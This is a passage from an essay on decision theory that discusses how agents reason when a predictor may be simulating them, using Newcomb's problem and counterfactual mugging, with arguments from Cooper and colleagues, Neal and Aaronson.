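An agent that expects to follow this policy can reason that if it is in the predictor's position, nothing it does matters, because nobody is going to drink the wine. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe because the predictor knew it wouldn't drink, so drinking would gain 1. As long as the agent gives any credence to being the real one, drinking looks better overall, so it abandons the best policy.

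Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief avoids this if it meets two modest conditions. The first is that an agent gives some credence to being an exact copy of itself, if one exists, and treats its own act as making that copy more likely to do the same. The second is that the agent gives no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. An agent that compares whole policies doesn't drink the wine, because drinking with probability $p$ is worth $-100p$.

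The results also require that the instances can randomise independently. Suppose there are two boxes, and each costs $1 to take. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation leaves. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If the real agent and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, the real agent's expected profit is $0.50. If their coins always land alike, as they would for two runs of a program with the same random seed, the real agent always picks the empty box and loses $1.

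With matching coins, the best policy is to take neither box. But a causal reasoner who expects to take neither thinks that, if she is the real agent, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so taking one is worth $0.50. If she is the simulation, the real agent won't take a box anyway, so her choice makes no difference. She therefore prefers to deviate from the best policy, as before, while an agent that chooses one policy for both instances still follows it.

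### What the copy cares about

A copy that cares only about itself gains nothing by taking one box, because the predictor will presumably switch it off before it can spend the million. Neal therefore assumes that the copy has sympathy for the real agent, or that both meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that this assumption may be a weak point.

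At the usual stakes, the copy needs to care only a little about the real agent. An agent with an even chance of being either will take one box if the copy values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. In counterfactual mugging, the copy needs to value that dollar at more than a cent. But if the reward on heads were $101 instead of $10,000, it would need to value the dollar at more than 99 cents.

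A narrow hybrid that cares only about its own money, whichever instance it is, would refuse to pay, because it has an even chance of losing $100 and no chance of gaining anything for itself. The day before, it would have wanted to be an agent that pays, so running a copy doesn't remove the instability for selfish agents. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal that refers to the real bank account, since the copy would then share that goal. The essay suggests that one would want to build in this behaviour.

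### Evidence of being real

An agent might see evidence that it isn't the copy. Suppose it notices something that the real agent is sure to see and that a copy would see with probability *e*. In counterfactual mugging, the hybrid still pays if *e* is above 1%, so it needs quite strong evidence to refuse.

If a predictor works by simulating the agent, it is hard to see how the predictor could be reliable while the agent has good evidence of being real. To predict what the agent will do after seeing apparent proof that it is real, the predictor has to show its copy the same proof, which then can't tell the agent whether it is the copy. If the copy sees something different, the predictor learns what the agent would do in another situation, and may be wrong about this one.

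A more philosophical way to resist appeals to an "externalist" view of evidence, on which what a person's evidence supports can depend on facts outside her head. Somebody looking at real boxes might then have better evidence than a copy looking at simulated ones, even if their experiences feel exactly alike. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, considers whether such a view could block a general argument that he is probably living in a computer simulation. The view helps little in the predictor's game. If the real agent concludes that it is real and refuses to pay, the copy will wrongly conclude the same and also refuse, so the agent will get nothing when the coin lands heads.

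### Predictors that run nobody

The harder objection is that a predictor may not need a copy. It could read the agent's program and prove what the program will do. It could also use statistics, perhaps by asking people whether they have read about Newcomb's problem and which answer they liked.

Aaronson argues that really reliable prediction takes more than this, because an agent could base its choice on anything in its memory. He imagines someone who thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a chocolate bar, counts the letters in their names, and takes one box because the total is odd. He argues that a predictor that could foresee this could also foresee everything else about her, so he counts it as containing another instance of her. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues similarly that an agent could defeat the prediction by using any part of its thinking that the predictor failed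 to simulate. Neal argues that those who disagree must explain how anyone could predict so well without either simulation or backward causation.

Those arguments work for agents that try to be unpredictable, but most agents have no reason to. One commenter tells Aaronson that if his solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes a weaker predictor, Omicron, which can't foresee what you would draw but can easily foresee whether you will take one box. Omicron contains your procedure for making this decision but not a person with your experiences. A hybrid agent with a short, clear decision rule would be especially easy to predict. If it refuses to pay a predictor that runs no copy, it could lose the $10,000 because the predictor can foresee the refusal.

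Cooper and colleagues mention a reply that doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Perhaps an agent should identify with something based only on how that thing behaves. If the agent is certain that a prediction will match its act, it could then treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself, even if the prediction is only the last line of a proof. On heads, every perfectly accurate mugger would then have something that counts as a copy, so the hybrid would always pay.

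Requiring certainty would make an agent pay a predictor that is always right but refuse to pay one that errs once in a million games, although the two deals are almost equally good. The generalised rule avoids this abrupt change because its weights change only slightly when a prediction follows the agent's policy slightly less closely.

The reply creates a larger problem for the hybrid. The proof that the narrow version follows the advance plan assumed that its instruction for an observation makes no difference in worlds where nobody makes that observation. This assumption becomes true by definition if anything that responds to the instruction counts as someone making the observation. The hybrid then pays every mugger whose offer was a good bet in advance, including the one whose coin would have turned the sky green. "Someone makes this observation" no longer means that anyone has seen or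 heard anything, and updating on it can never make the agent depart from the advance plan.
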